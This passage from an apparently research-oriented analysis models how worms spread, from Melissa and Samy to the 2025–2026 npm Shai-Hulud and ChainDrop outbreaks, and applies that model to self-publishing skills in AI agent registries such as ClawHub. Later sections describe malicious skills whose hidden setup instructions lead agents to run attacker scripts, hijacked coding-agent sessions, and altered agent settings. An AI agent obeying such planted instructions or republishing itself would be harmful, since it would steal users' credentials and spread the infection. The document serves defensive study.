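Melissa (1999) and ILOVEYOU (2000) spread by email to addresses they found on infected computers, and both needed a recipient to open an attachment. Melissa's was a Word document containing a small program, sent with a message that seemed important and appeared to come from someone the recipient knew. ILOVEYOU's was presented as a love letter. An address book is a much better source of targets than random scanning because nearly all its addresses are in use and the people who receive the messages have some reason to trust the sender. But each new infection had to wait until someone read their email.

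Researchers could count Code Red and Slammer infections by monitoring large blocks of unused addresses, which received the worms' random scans. Melissa and ILOVEYOU spread by email, which does not reach those addresses, so neither has a reliable doubling time. Estimates for ILOVEYOU range from hundreds of thousands of infected computers to tens of millions. Both worms faded as antivirus companies identified them and mail servers began to filter them out. Staniford and colleagues warn that such filters do little in the first minutes to hours of an outbreak, because a server can't recognize a worm until it has the worm's signature.

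The Samy worm spread among user profiles on MySpace, then one of the most popular websites. When a logged-in user viewed an infected profile, a script ran in the user's browser, sent a friend request to the worm's author and copied itself into the user's profile. The author, a teenager who went by Samy, released the worm just after midnight on 4 October 2005.

Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* reports that the teenager who wrote a MySpace worm had 200 friend requests after eight hours. After 13 hours he had more than 2,500 new friends and another 6,400 requests. If friend requests roughly track infections, the number of infections doubled about every 63 minutes in the first eight hours and every 55 minutes in the next five. The worm passed a million users within about 20 hours, which fits that pace, and MySpace then took the whole site offline to remove it.

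### Doubling times compared

| Worm | How it found hosts | What started it | Early doubling time | Recorded size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Lists on infected machines | The worm itself | No reliable figure | Hundreds or thousands of machines |
| Melissa, 1999 | Addresses on infected machines | Opening an attachment | No reliable figure | No reliable count |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Addresses on infected machines | Opening an attachment | No reliable figure | No reliable count |
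| Code Red, 2001 | Random scanning | The worm itself | 37 minutes as published; 23–26 from the fitted K | More than 359,000 addresses |
| Slammer, 2003 | Random scanning | The worm itself | 8.5 seconds as published; about 6 from the estimated K | At least 74,856 addresses |
| Samy, 2005 | Waiting for profile visitors | Viewing a profile | About an hour, from friend requests | More than a million users |

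Code Red and Slammer have two figures each because their published doubling times don't quite match their published growth constants (K). A worm growing exponentially doubles every ln 2/K, or about 0.69/K. For Slammer, with a K of seven infections per minute, that is 5.9 seconds. The published 8.5 seconds matches 1/K, the average time an infected machine takes to infect another. The total doubles sooner than that because newly infected machines start infecting others in the meantime. Code Red's published 37 minutes is likewise close to 1/K for a K of 1.6 per hour.

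It isn't certain which of Slammer's two numbers is wrong. At 4,000 scans per second and with 75,000 vulnerable machines, an infected machine would infect only about 4.2 others per minute, and the number of infected machines would double every ten seconds. With more vulnerable machines, the doubling time would be shorter. These estimates all fall between six and ten seconds.

A worm dies out if the average infection lasts less than 1/K. To hold R below one by clean-up alone, defenders would have had to clean each machine within about nine seconds on average for Slammer, and within 33 to 37 minutes for Code Red. For Samy, they would have had about 87 minutes per profile if it doubled hourly. People can't respond in nine seconds, so Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms like Slammer must be automatic. Even 87 minutes is short for a moderator who has to find the infected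 page first.

### The clock of a skill worm

A self-publishing skill is mostly what Weaver and colleagues call a passive worm. It puts a copy of itself in the registry and spreads when someone installs it. The most similar worm in their taxonomy is Gnuman, which answered every search on the file-sharing network Gnutella with a copy of itself. Users had to run the file, and Gnuman spread slowly. A skill worm spreads through the registry's normal downloads, so it doesn't produce the kind of burst of unusual traffic that exposed Code Red and Slammer.

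Weaver and colleagues also distinguish between worms that all victims download from one place and worms whose copies spread from many places. A self-publishing skill would be the second kind, since every infected listing is a source.

A skill activates in two stages. A user or agent first installs it or receives it as an update, and then a task has to require it. When someone installs a skill for a job they are about to do, both stages may pass within minutes. An update can arrive unrequested, so it counts as a scheduled process in the taxonomy. Early update programs did not check where an update came from. Once they did, an attacker needed the publisher's keys. The login token on a skill author's machine now serves much the same purpose.

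Faster hardware or a better network connection would do little to speed up a skill worm. Its generation time, from one infection to the next, is roughly the wait for an install or update, plus the wait for a first use, plus any delay before the new copy becomes available. An agent that checks for updates once a day receives a new version after half a day on average, and one that checks weekly receives it after three and a half days. If an agent uses the skill about once a week, the wait for the first use may be longer than the wait for the update.

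When all generations take the same time G, the number of new infections doubles every G × ln 2/ln R. With a generation time of three days and an R of two, it doubles every three days, so a single infection would lead to about a thousand new infections in the generation a month later. With an R of 1.2, the doubling time is over 11 days, and the same growth would take nearly four months. Judging by these numbers, which are only illustrative, a registry response that would be far too late for Slammer could still be early for a skill. But if agents updated hourly and used the skill on a schedule, the generation time could fall to an hour or two, and the worm would then spread about as fast as Samy.

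Working hours may also affect how fast a worm spreads. Code Red infected many office computers whose users probably didn't know they were running a web server. Moore and colleagues saw active infections rise at about eight in the morning and fall in the evening as people switched their machines off. An agent on a laptop would follow a similar pattern, while one on a server could install and publish skills all night.

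### Samy as a precedent

Samy resembles a skill worm more closely than Slammer does because every copy was on a platform that one company ran. Slammer went directly from machine to machine, and no one could remove it everywhere. Samy had to write each copy into a MySpace profile and wait for a visitor, just as a self-publishing skill has to write each copy into a listing and wait for an install. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) calls channels that some agents write to and others read shared environments, and it includes package registries among them.

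Samy also used its victims' logged-in sessions, so it didn't need to steal passwords, and MySpace accepted its changes as the users' own. A skill that publishes through an agent whose user is logged in to the registry would work the same way. Because MySpace had a single operator, it could stop the worm completely by closing the site, whereas nobody could have shut down the Internet to stop Slammer.

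The biggest difference is how many victims can publish. Practically every logged-in visitor to MySpace had a profile to write to, so the factor a in the registry formula was close to one. OpenClaw users can install skills without logging in to ClawHub, so most infected agents might be unable to spread the worm. MySpace also had 9.5 billion page views in September 2005, over 300 million a day, and viewing a page takes far less commitment than installing a skill. With infections doubling every hour, each infected profile produced about 17 new ones per day. In the previous section's worked example, each infected listing leads to one new listing per day, even though every agent that publishes infects four others.

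A skill worm that used written instructions would also work less reliably than Samy's script. But a maintainer's infected release could reach everyone who has automatic updates on, even if they never visit the listing.

A self-publishing skill would be harder to remove than the Samy worm was for MySpace. Samy existed only in MySpace profiles, so cleaning them removed the worm completely. Taking down every infected skill listing would prevent new installs but leave the copies already on users' machines. Any agent that still had publishing authority could then upload the skill again, to the same registry or to another that accepts the same format.

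## Worms in software package registries, 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, worms from one family have spread through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, by publishing copies of themselves from victims' accounts. A skill worm would have to do the same in a skill registry such as ClawHub, so these outbreaks are the closest real precedent.

A package is a bundle of code that developers build into their own software. Most packages rely on others, which npm installs along with them, so a developer can receive an infected package without ever having heard of it. In most of these outbreaks, a script in the infected package ran automatically when someone installed it and searched the machine for passwords and access tokens. If the worm found a token that could publish to npm, it added itself to packages it could publish with that token and released them as new versions. Installing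 one of those versions could start the same process on another machine.

Many hosts were build servers rather than personal computers. Companies use build servers to test and release software, so the servers install packages many times a day and often hold publishing credentials.

Nicholas Weaver, lead author of the worm taxonomy in the previous section, told Krebs on Security (2025) that the first of these worms was "a supply chain attack that conducts a supply chain attack".

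### Shai-Hulud and Shai-Hulud 2.0

The first worm, Shai-Hulud, is named after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Krebs on Security that it altered its first package at about 17:58 UTC on 14 September 2025. Two days later it had infected at least 187 packages. For each npm token it found, the worm infected up to 20 packages, starting with the most popular. At least 25 of the infected packages belonged to the security company CrowdStrike, which suggests that the worm found more than one token there.

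Counts for the whole wave differ. CodeAnt AI, a code-review company, reports over 200 affected packages and over 500 malicious versions between 14 and 18 September. Other tallies list about 180 packages but over 700 versions, released from more than 40 accounts. Versions outnumber packages because the worm could infect the same package several times.

The number of infected machines is unknown. Trend Micro, whose security software runs on many company computers, had not detected the worm on any of them when it published its analysis. The worm may have needed only a few well-placed machines, or run mostly on machines without that software.

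In October 2025, malware called GlassWorm appeared in Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors. It stole publishing credentials that could be used to infect more extensions. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, disputed that it was a self-replicating worm in the usual sense, because the theft of credentials came first and led to the further releases. Under the definition used here, whether GlassWorm was a worm depends on whether the attackers had to make those releases themselves.

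Shai-Hulud 2.0 also started on Open VSX. Eriksen's *Shai Hulud 2.0* traces it to an extension for AsyncAPI, a set of developer tools. The attackers stole a token from one of AsyncAPI's code repositories on 22 November and released an infected version of the extension at 23:36 UTC the next day. The extension installed the worm, which then spread through npm. A worm can therefore enter one registry through another, and one could spread from npm to a skill registry in the same way if a machine held credentials for both.

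On 24 November, Aikido counted 492 infected packages, according to CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack*. The security company Datadog counted 796, a figure Matsuoka cites. The lower count comes from the first full day, when the worm was still spreading. The worm could infect up to 100 packages per victim, more than its predecessor could, according to Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*.

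The worm published what it stole in more than 25,000 public GitHub repositories, but that isn't a count of victims, because one account can hold many repositories. In a later outbreak, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 453 such repositories across just five accounts.

Shai-Hulud 2.0 tried to destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data. This did not lower its reproduction number (R), because it could not have spread from those machines anyway.

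### Mini Shai-Hulud

The next waves, together called Mini Shai-Hulud, came in spring 2026. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) dates the start to 29 April, when four packages from the software company SAP were found to be infected. A package in PyPI, the Python registry, followed the next day. In early May the worm reached an npm package from the customer-service company Intercom, using credentials it had stolen through the SAP packages. This is one of the few transmissions in these outbreaks for which researchers named both the source and the victim.

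A larger wave began on 11 May with TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. The attackers got into its automated release process and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. Two security companies had detected them by the end of those six minutes, and TanStack shut down its release systems after about 20 minutes. But the infected versions stayed available for hours because npm did not let TanStack withdraw versions that other packages depended on, according to devtake's account of TanStack's review.

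By 12 May the wave had reached 172 packages, with 403 malicious versions. Semgrep also gives a figure of "400+ packages", which seems to be the number of versions. The worm could have reached at most 73 of the 172 packages on its own, because the attackers had published the 42 TanStack packages directly and Semgrep attributes 57 packages from the automation company UiPath to a parallel attack. Semgrep suspects that the attackers compromised some of these 73 separately too.

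On 19 May, attackers took over an npm account that maintained 547 packages, including many from AntV, a collection of charting tools. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* reports 637 malicious versions within 22 minutes, across 317 or 314 packages (the page gives both figures). Most of these packages received two malicious versions. Shah's *Mini Shai-Hulud strikes again* counts over 2,700 new GitHub repositories made with stolen tokens, so the infection had affected other people's accounts. However, nearly all the packages in SafeDep's count came from the one npm account.

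Akamai reports that the worm's source code appeared on GitHub the day after the TanStack wave, and copycats began to use it. Since then, the name "Shai-Hulud" has no longer referred to one group of attackers.

### ChainDrop

ChainDrop started on 4 August 2026 with keyv, a small data-storage package downloaded about 154 million times a week, mostly because other packages need it. The attackers took over the maintainer's GitHub account, changed the code there and let the project's own release system publish it, so the infected version carried a genuine certificate of origin. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, reconstructs the day almost minute by minute.

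| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:35 | Infected version of keyv appears on npm |
| 09:38 | First infected package from another publisher |
| 10:09–10:14 | Attackers release nine more of the maintainer's packages, two of them about as popular as keyv |
| 10:12–10:39 | Infected packages appear under seven more publishers' names |
| 10:17 | First public alarm |
| 10:39 | npm starts removing infected versions |
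| About 11:15 | npm users get the previous, clean version of keyv again |
| 13:20 | Last new releases in Likhith's count |

According to Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026), an even earlier warning came at 09:08, when a comment from the maintainer's own account pointed out unexpected files in the code and advised against publishing anything until someone had investigated. The infected version came out 27 minutes later.

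Likhith counted 444 infected packages with 2,212 malicious versions. Eleven of the packages belonged to the keyv maintainer and 433 to others. The company Integrity360 gives similar totals of 452 packages and 2,251 versions. Aikido found 868 packages but only 1,381 versions. TechRadar's headline, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, wrongly gives the number of versions as the number of packages. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) correctly reports over 1,300 versions.

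Aikido still has nearly twice as many packages as Likhith but far fewer versions, and a later cutoff can't explain both differences. Part of the explanation may be that ChainDrop re-released dozens of old versions of some packages, which one company might count and another might not. On the day itself, SafeDep had checked 353 versions of 79 packages directly in the registry. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) noted that nobody could yet reproduce the larger totals from a complete public list. Likhith's count is the most useful here because it breaks the packages down by publisher.

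Katie Paxton-Fear, a security researcher at Semgrep, said that ChainDrop needed no new technique (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). She advised companies to treat any installation of an infected package as a possible theft of credentials, even if they never used the package.

### Coding agents as carriers

ChainDrop also altered the settings of coding agents. When it had access to a code repository, it could add settings that reran the worm whenever a developer started a Claude Code session there or opened the project in the editor Visual Studio Code. A developer who copied the project could be infected this way without installing the infected package. Semgrep and SafeDep describe the same feature in the May waves.

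Unit 42 found that in the version it examined, only the editor's setting led to a working copy of the worm, while the Claude Code setting pointed to a missing file. Datadog Security Labs, however, treats both settings as able to restart the infection.

These settings made the software around the model run ordinary code, so the model had no chance to refuse. ChainDrop shows that a coding agent can trigger a worm's code, but it doesn't show how often an agent would follow a harmful skill's written instructions.

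The worm also searched for the stored credentials of AI tools, including Claude Code and OpenClaw. The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) describes a case in which, according to Google's security firm Mandiant, an attacker took over an AI coding session in progress, stole GitHub tokens from it and planted Shai-Hulud in about 100 repositories. One agent session may therefore be able to publish to far more places than its user has in mind.

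### Since ChainDrop

On 7 September 2026, four infected packages appeared on npm within an hour. They contained a file identical to the one in the AntV wave 111 days earlier. npm had since begun to hold every new release for five to 15 minutes and scan it, but the worm still got through. Eriksen, quoted in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026), did not expect scanners to catch everything but thought they should catch a file that researchers had been describing in public for months. The outbreak stayed small, and Corgea, a security company, describes the infected releases as brief.

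Later that month, a worm infected npm and PyPI at the same time through packages from the AI company MemTensor. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (One worm seized npm and PyPI at the same time), reports that it activated when someone ran the code, not when they installed the package. A worm in an agent skill would likewise activate when the skill was first used.

The latest case, on 8 October, involved Tensorlake, a package for running AI agents in sandboxes. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) confirms that the infected version could republish itself. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) reports that researchers noticed it within minutes, npm removed it, and a clean version followed. Trent mentions no other infected packages.

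| Outbreak | Start | Infected packages | Malicious versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud | 14 September 2025 | About 180 to over 200 | Over 500 to over 700 |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | 23 November 2025 | 492 to 796 | No figure |
| TanStack wave | 11 May 2026 | 172 | 403 |
| AntV wave | 19 May 2026 | 314 to 317 | 637 |
| ChainDrop | 4 August 2026 | 444 to 868 | 1,381 to 2,251 |
| Recurrence | 7 September 2026 | 4 | No figure |
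| Tensorlake | 8 October 2026 | 1 | 1 |

### Estimating the factors

For software packages, the infected agent in the registry formula R = a × m × λ × T × c corresponds to an infected developer machine or build server, and the listing corresponds to a package.

The best-documented factor is m, the number of packages that a publishing host infects. In the first wave, about 180 packages were infected from some 40 accounts, an average of four or five per account. For ChainDrop, Likhith lists 14 namespaces (shared prefixes that usually belong to one organization each) apart from the keyv maintainer's. They had 407 infected packages, an average of 29 per namespace, but the median was only 6.5, and three namespaces accounted for 293 of the packages. If these counts follow a negative binomial distribution, their mean and variance give a k of about 0.5. The counts must vary more across all infected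 hosts, because most hosts published nothing and aren't on the list.

One of the keyv maintainer's infected packages stayed available for about 28 minutes and keyv itself for about 100. Two others were still up when Likhith last checked, more than seven and a half hours after their release. T therefore ranged from about 0.02 days to over 0.3. In the TanStack wave, the first alarm came after six minutes but removal took hours, so most of T was the time between somebody recognizing the worm and npm acting on it.

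No one has measured a, the chance that an infected host can publish, for any outbreak. Datadog Security Labs found that ChainDrop could republish packages only with tokens that were exempt from a second login step and had permission to change packages, which must have excluded many hosts. In a search of roughly 44,000 public build runs on GitHub, Likhith found ten that had contacted the attackers' server, not counting StepSecurity's own tests. All ten belonged to Backstage, an open-source project, and held no stored secrets, so the worm ran but had nothing to publish with and could not spread from there. Ten runs from one project are too few to estimate a.

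Conversion, c, was probably high wherever the worm could run, because npm ran the script automatically. It was still below 1 because the first Shai-Hulud skipped Windows machines and ChainDrop could spread through npm only on Linux and macOS.

That leaves λ, the rate of new infected installs. Reports usually give download counts instead, such as the two billion a month for the packages in ChainDrop. Those counts describe normal traffic, most of which would have gone to older, clean versions. For example, keyv normally gets about 1.5 million downloads in 100 minutes, but we don't know how many of those were for the infected version.

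It is still possible to estimate roughly how many weekly downloads a publisher's packages needed, in total, to infect one other publisher on average. If all 14 namespaces caught ChainDrop from keyv, its 154 million weekly downloads led to 14 newly infected publishers, or one for every 11 million. Using 11 million as the threshold assumes that npm took as long to remove other publishers' packages as it took to remove keyv, and that the same share of downloads were infected. If the keyv maintainer's ten other packages also spread the worm in proportion to their downloads, the threshold would be about 37 million. It would be higher still if some of the 14 caught the worm from each other, and lower if the list is missing publishers, as Aikido's larger count suggests.

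Few accounts have packages that popular. Nine of the most downloaded packages in the AntV account together get about 16 million downloads a month, or under four million a week. Given these numbers, ChainDrop may have had an R well above one at keyv and below one almost everywhere else. Its size would then depend more on where it started than on its ability to keep spreading. Tensorlake, with about 12,000 downloads a week, fits this pattern, but its quick removal could explain the lack of spread equally well.

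### Why nobody can read off R

Researchers would need to know who infected whom to measure R directly. In a disease outbreak, they can trace infections by interviewing patients and comparing the pathogen's genes. ChainDrop's main file was identical in every package, so comparing copies doesn't show which came from which. A developer's machine may also have installed several infected packages within the same hour, which could hide the source. Semgrep says the smaller victims in the TanStack wave almost certainly got the worm from earlier victims, but it infers this from the timing and the kind of victim.

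The final count of infected publishers can't replace this information. If attackers infected one publisher and the worm spread from there to 14 others, the 15 publishers each infected 0.93 others on average (14/15). The average is the same whether the first publisher infected all 14 or each infected the next in a chain. It is below one in any outbreak that starts from one case and then ends, even if R was ten at the start.

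R can normally be calculated from the growth rate if the generation time is known. The first package from another publisher appeared just over three minutes after keyv. If keyv was the source, a generation could take three minutes, much less than Code Red's doubling time. But ChainDrop's early growth did not follow a smooth exponential curve. No other publisher appears in the timeline for the next 34 minutes. Seven namespaces then followed within half an hour, starting just after the attackers began releasing nine more packages by hand, two of them extremely popular. The acceleration may therefore be due to these manual releases rather than a new generation of the worm.

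The attackers' own activity also makes R harder to estimate for most of the other waves. They could use stolen credentials by hand, start parallel attacks or save credentials for later. A count of infected packages includes any infections that resulted, while R should include only those the worm caused by itself.

### Why the waves stopped

Removing infected versions had the clearest recorded effect. Backstage's builds stopped contacting the attackers' server after 10:40 on the day of ChainDrop, one minute after npm began the removals. Likhith attributes this to the removals and to StepSecurity adding the server to its block list, though the affected builds ran in a mode that recorded traffic without blocking it. New infected packages continued to appear elsewhere until at least 13:20, because machines already infected with the worm could still publish.

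Revoking credentials takes away a host's ability to publish. CrowdStrike replaced its keys soon after it found the first Shai-Hulud in its packages. Revocation became more dangerous in later waves. Semgrep reports that the May version of the worm monitored the stolen GitHub token and deleted the user's files if somebody revoked it. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) therefore warned victims of ChainDrop not to revoke tokens first. Unit 42 found the same function in ChainDrop but no sign that anything in its sample activated it. Even an inactive threat can help a worm if it makes victims wait, because the host can keep publishing in the meantime.

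Failures in the attackers' infrastructure explain little about why the worms slowed. During the first Shai-Hulud, the web address that received stolen data stopped working because it got too much traffic, and the spread slowed at around the same time. But an infected machine did not need that address to spread the worm, because it published with the token it had just found. Shai-Hulud 2.0 had no central server. On the evening of 4 August, ChainDrop's operators moved to a new server, and within 19 hours Unit 42 saw victims on four continents connecting to it. Those machines were still infected and under the attackers' influence after npm had removed most of the packages.

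A worm can run out of targets within a single account. Once it has infected everything a token controls, the token is of no more use for spreading, and the caps of 20 and 100 packages stopped the spread from an account even sooner. But the later waves found hundreds of new packages within hours, so the registry as a whole still had plenty of susceptible publishers.

Chance and working hours may also have mattered. When Eriksen spoke to Krebs on Security, no new package had been infected for about six hours, but he thought this might change once developers on the American east coast started work. He said the worm could lie dormant until one person installed it by accident, and he was especially worried about a superspreader. In the branching model, an outbreak also depends on chance and a few superspreaders when spread is very uneven.

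Cleaned machines can also be reinfected, as in an SIS model. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes companies that used their own infected packages internally. When they rebuilt a system and installed their software on it, the worm could come back.

In 2025, Weaver proposed requiring a person to approve every release with a phishing-resistant login method, which he expected to throttle such attacks before they could spread. ChainDrop supports his proposal in part, because the worm spread itself using tokens that could skip the second login step. The rule would also have to cover automated releases, because the infected keyv came out through the project's regular release system, which needed no stolen npm token and no human confirmation.

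## What is published and installed in skill registries

The install rate λ was the hardest factor to estimate in the npm outbreaks because nobody knew how many people had installed an infected version. That number is also unknown for skills, but researchers have measured related quantities, including how downloads are distributed among skills, how many skills are malicious and how long some of the malicious ones stayed available.

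### Growth and downloads on ClawHub

Xiong and Zhang collected ClawHub's public listings in March, June and July 2026. Listings rose from 33,399 to 65,175 in the 91 days to 22 June, and 63% of the June listings dated from March or April. The March total is a reconstruction because the June crawl overwrote part of the March data, but four ways of identifying a listing all gave growth of about 95%.

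Growth then slowed. On 14 July there were 68,096 listings, of which 63,574 were already there in June. The other 4,500 or so were added over 22 days, or roughly 200 a day, compared with about 850 a day in March. A worm that added 50 new listings a day would have been hard to notice in March, but in July it would have produced a fifth of all new skills. New versions of existing skills would stand out less, since 41% of listings already have more than one version.

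The June listings had 62.3 million downloads in total. The top 10% of skills received 46.93% of downloads, and the top 1% received 21%, an average of about 20,400 each. The median skill had 515 downloads, and skills in the less popular half averaged about 360.

These totals give a rough upper estimate of λ for installs through the registry. Listings from March and April were 53 to 113 days old on 22 June. An 80-day-old listing with the median number of downloads had averaged about six a day. If each download was a different susceptible agent installing the skill, R in the worked example would be 1.2, instead of the 2 that came from assuming ten installs a day. If half the downloads were repeats or automated requests, R would be 0.6.

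A listing of the same age in the top 1% would have received about 255 downloads a day, enough for an R of about 51 if nothing else changed. Popularity on ClawHub therefore varies enough that the same worm could be above or below the threshold, depending on which listings infected agents can publish to.

### Few reviews, many privileges

Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of skills on ClawHub had neither a star nor a comment, so most have no visible sign that anybody has examined them. Only 1.72% had a comment. Yet 85% of the skills they could read contained text suggesting some privileged action, including operating system commands in 58% and network access in 57%. They detected these by matching words and patterns, which doesn't show what a skill does when it runs. A self-publishing skill would need a command line and a network connection, and both requirements appear to be common on ClawHub.

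ClawHub listings also show the results of three automated scanners. One uses a language model, one checks the files against fixed rules, and the third is VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many antivirus engines. All three gave a definite result for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446, so they disagreed on 23,702.

To compare the scanners' accuracy, two reviewers judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Of the skills the reviewers thought needed attention, the scanner with the language model had flagged 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the rule-based scanner 22%. These percentages may not hold for the whole registry, because the sample came from 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy. "Needing attention" was also a much broader category than "malicious".

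Two of the study's sources became unavailable while it was under way, when a public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline and ClawHub stopped showing the text of comments. Without such an archive, outside researchers might not be able to work out afterwards which copy of a self-publishing skill came first.

### How often skills are malicious

The most careful estimate of how many published skills are malicious comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected every skill they could find on skills.rest and SkillsMP, two sites that index skills from public GitHub repositories, for a total of 98,380. They searched these for suspicious code and instructions and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers examined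 those 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total.

One actor had published 85 of the 157 (54.1%), using one template to imitate a different brand each time. Without that actor, the rate would be 0.07%.

The true rate is probably higher, because the test stopped each run after 60 seconds. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. If the other candidates are similar, the test missed about 80 attacks in total. Another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that had not fired during the test. Liu and colleagues do not establish that these skills were malicious, but if all such skills were, the overall rate would be about 4%.

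In the ClawHavoc campaign, attackers uploaded skills to ClawHub that installed password-stealing malware. Koi, the security company that named the campaign, found 341 of them. Many posed as cryptocurrency tools, and 29 had names that were close misspellings of "ClawHub". OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, counted 28 skills published between 27 and 29 January and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The attackers uploaded the skills themselves, so this increase, equivalent to doubling about once a day, was not the growth of a worm.

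Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, assembled 703 malicious ClawHub skills to test detection tools. They started from public reports and then searched for more skills by the same accounts. This method works well for finding malicious skills but can't show how common they are. Guo and colleagues also cite the security company Snyk, which confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984 on ClawHub. Unit 42 reports that Bitdefender, another security company, found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first weeks.

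| Who counted | Where | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | Skills that misbehaved in a test and that two reviewers judged malicious | 0.16% |
| Snyk | ClawHub | Skills with a confirmed malicious payload | 1.9% |
| Bitdefender | ClawHub, first weeks | Skills with a malicious payload | About 17% |
| Xiong and Zhang | ClawHub, June 2026 | Skills flagged by all three scanners | 0.7% |
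| Xiong and Zhang | ClawHub, June 2026 | Skills flagged by at least one scanner | 39% |

Much of the hundredfold gap between 0.16% and 17% could come from timing. The 414 skills that OpenSourceMalware counted would make up 17% of a registry with 2,400 skills, but only 0.6% of ClawHub at its June size. The choice of registry also matters, because the ClawHavoc attackers concentrated on ClawHub, which Liu and colleagues did not include.

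Definitions affect the figures even more. The last two rows of the table cover the same skills and scanners but differ by a factor of 54. Most flags only marked a skill as suspicious. The scanner that uses a language model labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

The security company Antiy attributed 1,184 malicious skills to one campaign, and JFrog, which sells software-security tools, counted 969. Calculating a rate from either total would require knowing how many skills the company examined.

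These rates show that getting a harmful skill published, the first step of the loop, has been easy. They don't enter the formula for R, which excludes uploads by attackers. How long such a skill stays up and how many agents act on it matter more for the threshold.

### How long malicious listings last

Ordinary listings last a long time. Xiong and Zhang found that 97.54% of the listings they saw in June were still visible 22 days later. At that rate, the average listing would last more than two years. None of the seven characteristics they tested, including downloads, stars and number of versions, consistently predicted which listings would disappear.

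The evidence on malicious listings is limited to scattered cases. Liu and colleagues write that nobody detected the skills they later reported during a three-month period. Skills had existed for about that long, so any one of them could have gone undetected for at most about three months. The sites had removed 147 of the 157 reported skills by the time the paper was submitted, and later removed the rest.

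After the first campaigns, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that had got through between February and May 2026. JFrog had publicly reported one of them in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported all five, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who cloned the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and listed the clones on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The clones were harmless when they appeared on 5 July, but the attacker added malicious instructions on 11 July. They stayed up until 2 August, when Vercel removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. By comparison, when the same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the Python package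 registry, researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour.

The malicious versions on skills.sh therefore had a lifetime T of about 22 days, nearly all of it before anyone raised the alarm. In the worked example, T was two days. Raising it to 22 and changing nothing else would increase R from 2 to 22. Faster removal would have helped in the TanStack wave on npm, where most of the delay came after the alarm, but it could have shortened T on skills.sh by at most 12 hours.

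These lifetimes are probably longer than average, because a malicious skill that disappears within minutes rarely gets its own report. A worm might also be easier to catch than the Paperclip clones, which stayed in one place, because a worm has to keep publishing, often from accounts whose owners may notice a release they did not make.

### From downloads to infected agents

By 1 August, the install counters of the Paperclip clones added up to more than 1.7 million, but Zenity Labs warns that this isn't the number of users. According to its figures, the most popular clone had 7,800 installs on the day of the attack, and all six together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Several clones later had about 300,000 installs each. The most likely explanation is that most people installed all six at once, so the total counted each of them about six times. In that case, there were at most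 about 300,000 separate installations of the set, and fewer users if some people or automated systems installed it repeatedly.

Not all of those installations led to an infection. Some people installed the clones while they were still harmless. The malicious instructions were in a setup guide, which the skills told the agent to open only if Paperclip needed installing or starting. An agent whose user already had Paperclip running might never have read it. Zenity Labs does not know how many victims there were. It advises treating a machine as compromised if the malicious code ran there, and investigating if a clone was only installed.

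Download counters can also miss installs. Xiong and Zhang left ClawHub's install counter out of their analysis because it was known to undercount, and the registry's figures don't include copies shared through other repositories. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found dozens of other dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names that somebody seemed to be reserving for later attacks.

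A test by the security company AIR came closer to counting infected agents. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR made a harmless skill for building web pages and got it accepted into a repository that already had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. It then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. The skill sent agents to an outside page for setup instructions, and AIR later changed that page so that agents following it would run a script, which only reported the user's email address. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, some on corporate accounts.

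This number is more informative than a download count because it includes only agents that read the instructions and acted on them. In the terms of the loop, AIR's skill completed the first three steps in each of those agents. But AIR has not said how many agents installed the skill and did nothing, so the figure can't be used to calculate conversion, c. The figure also comes only from AIR, which was about to launch its own skill marketplace and promoted it in the same announcement. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the number but adds no independent check.

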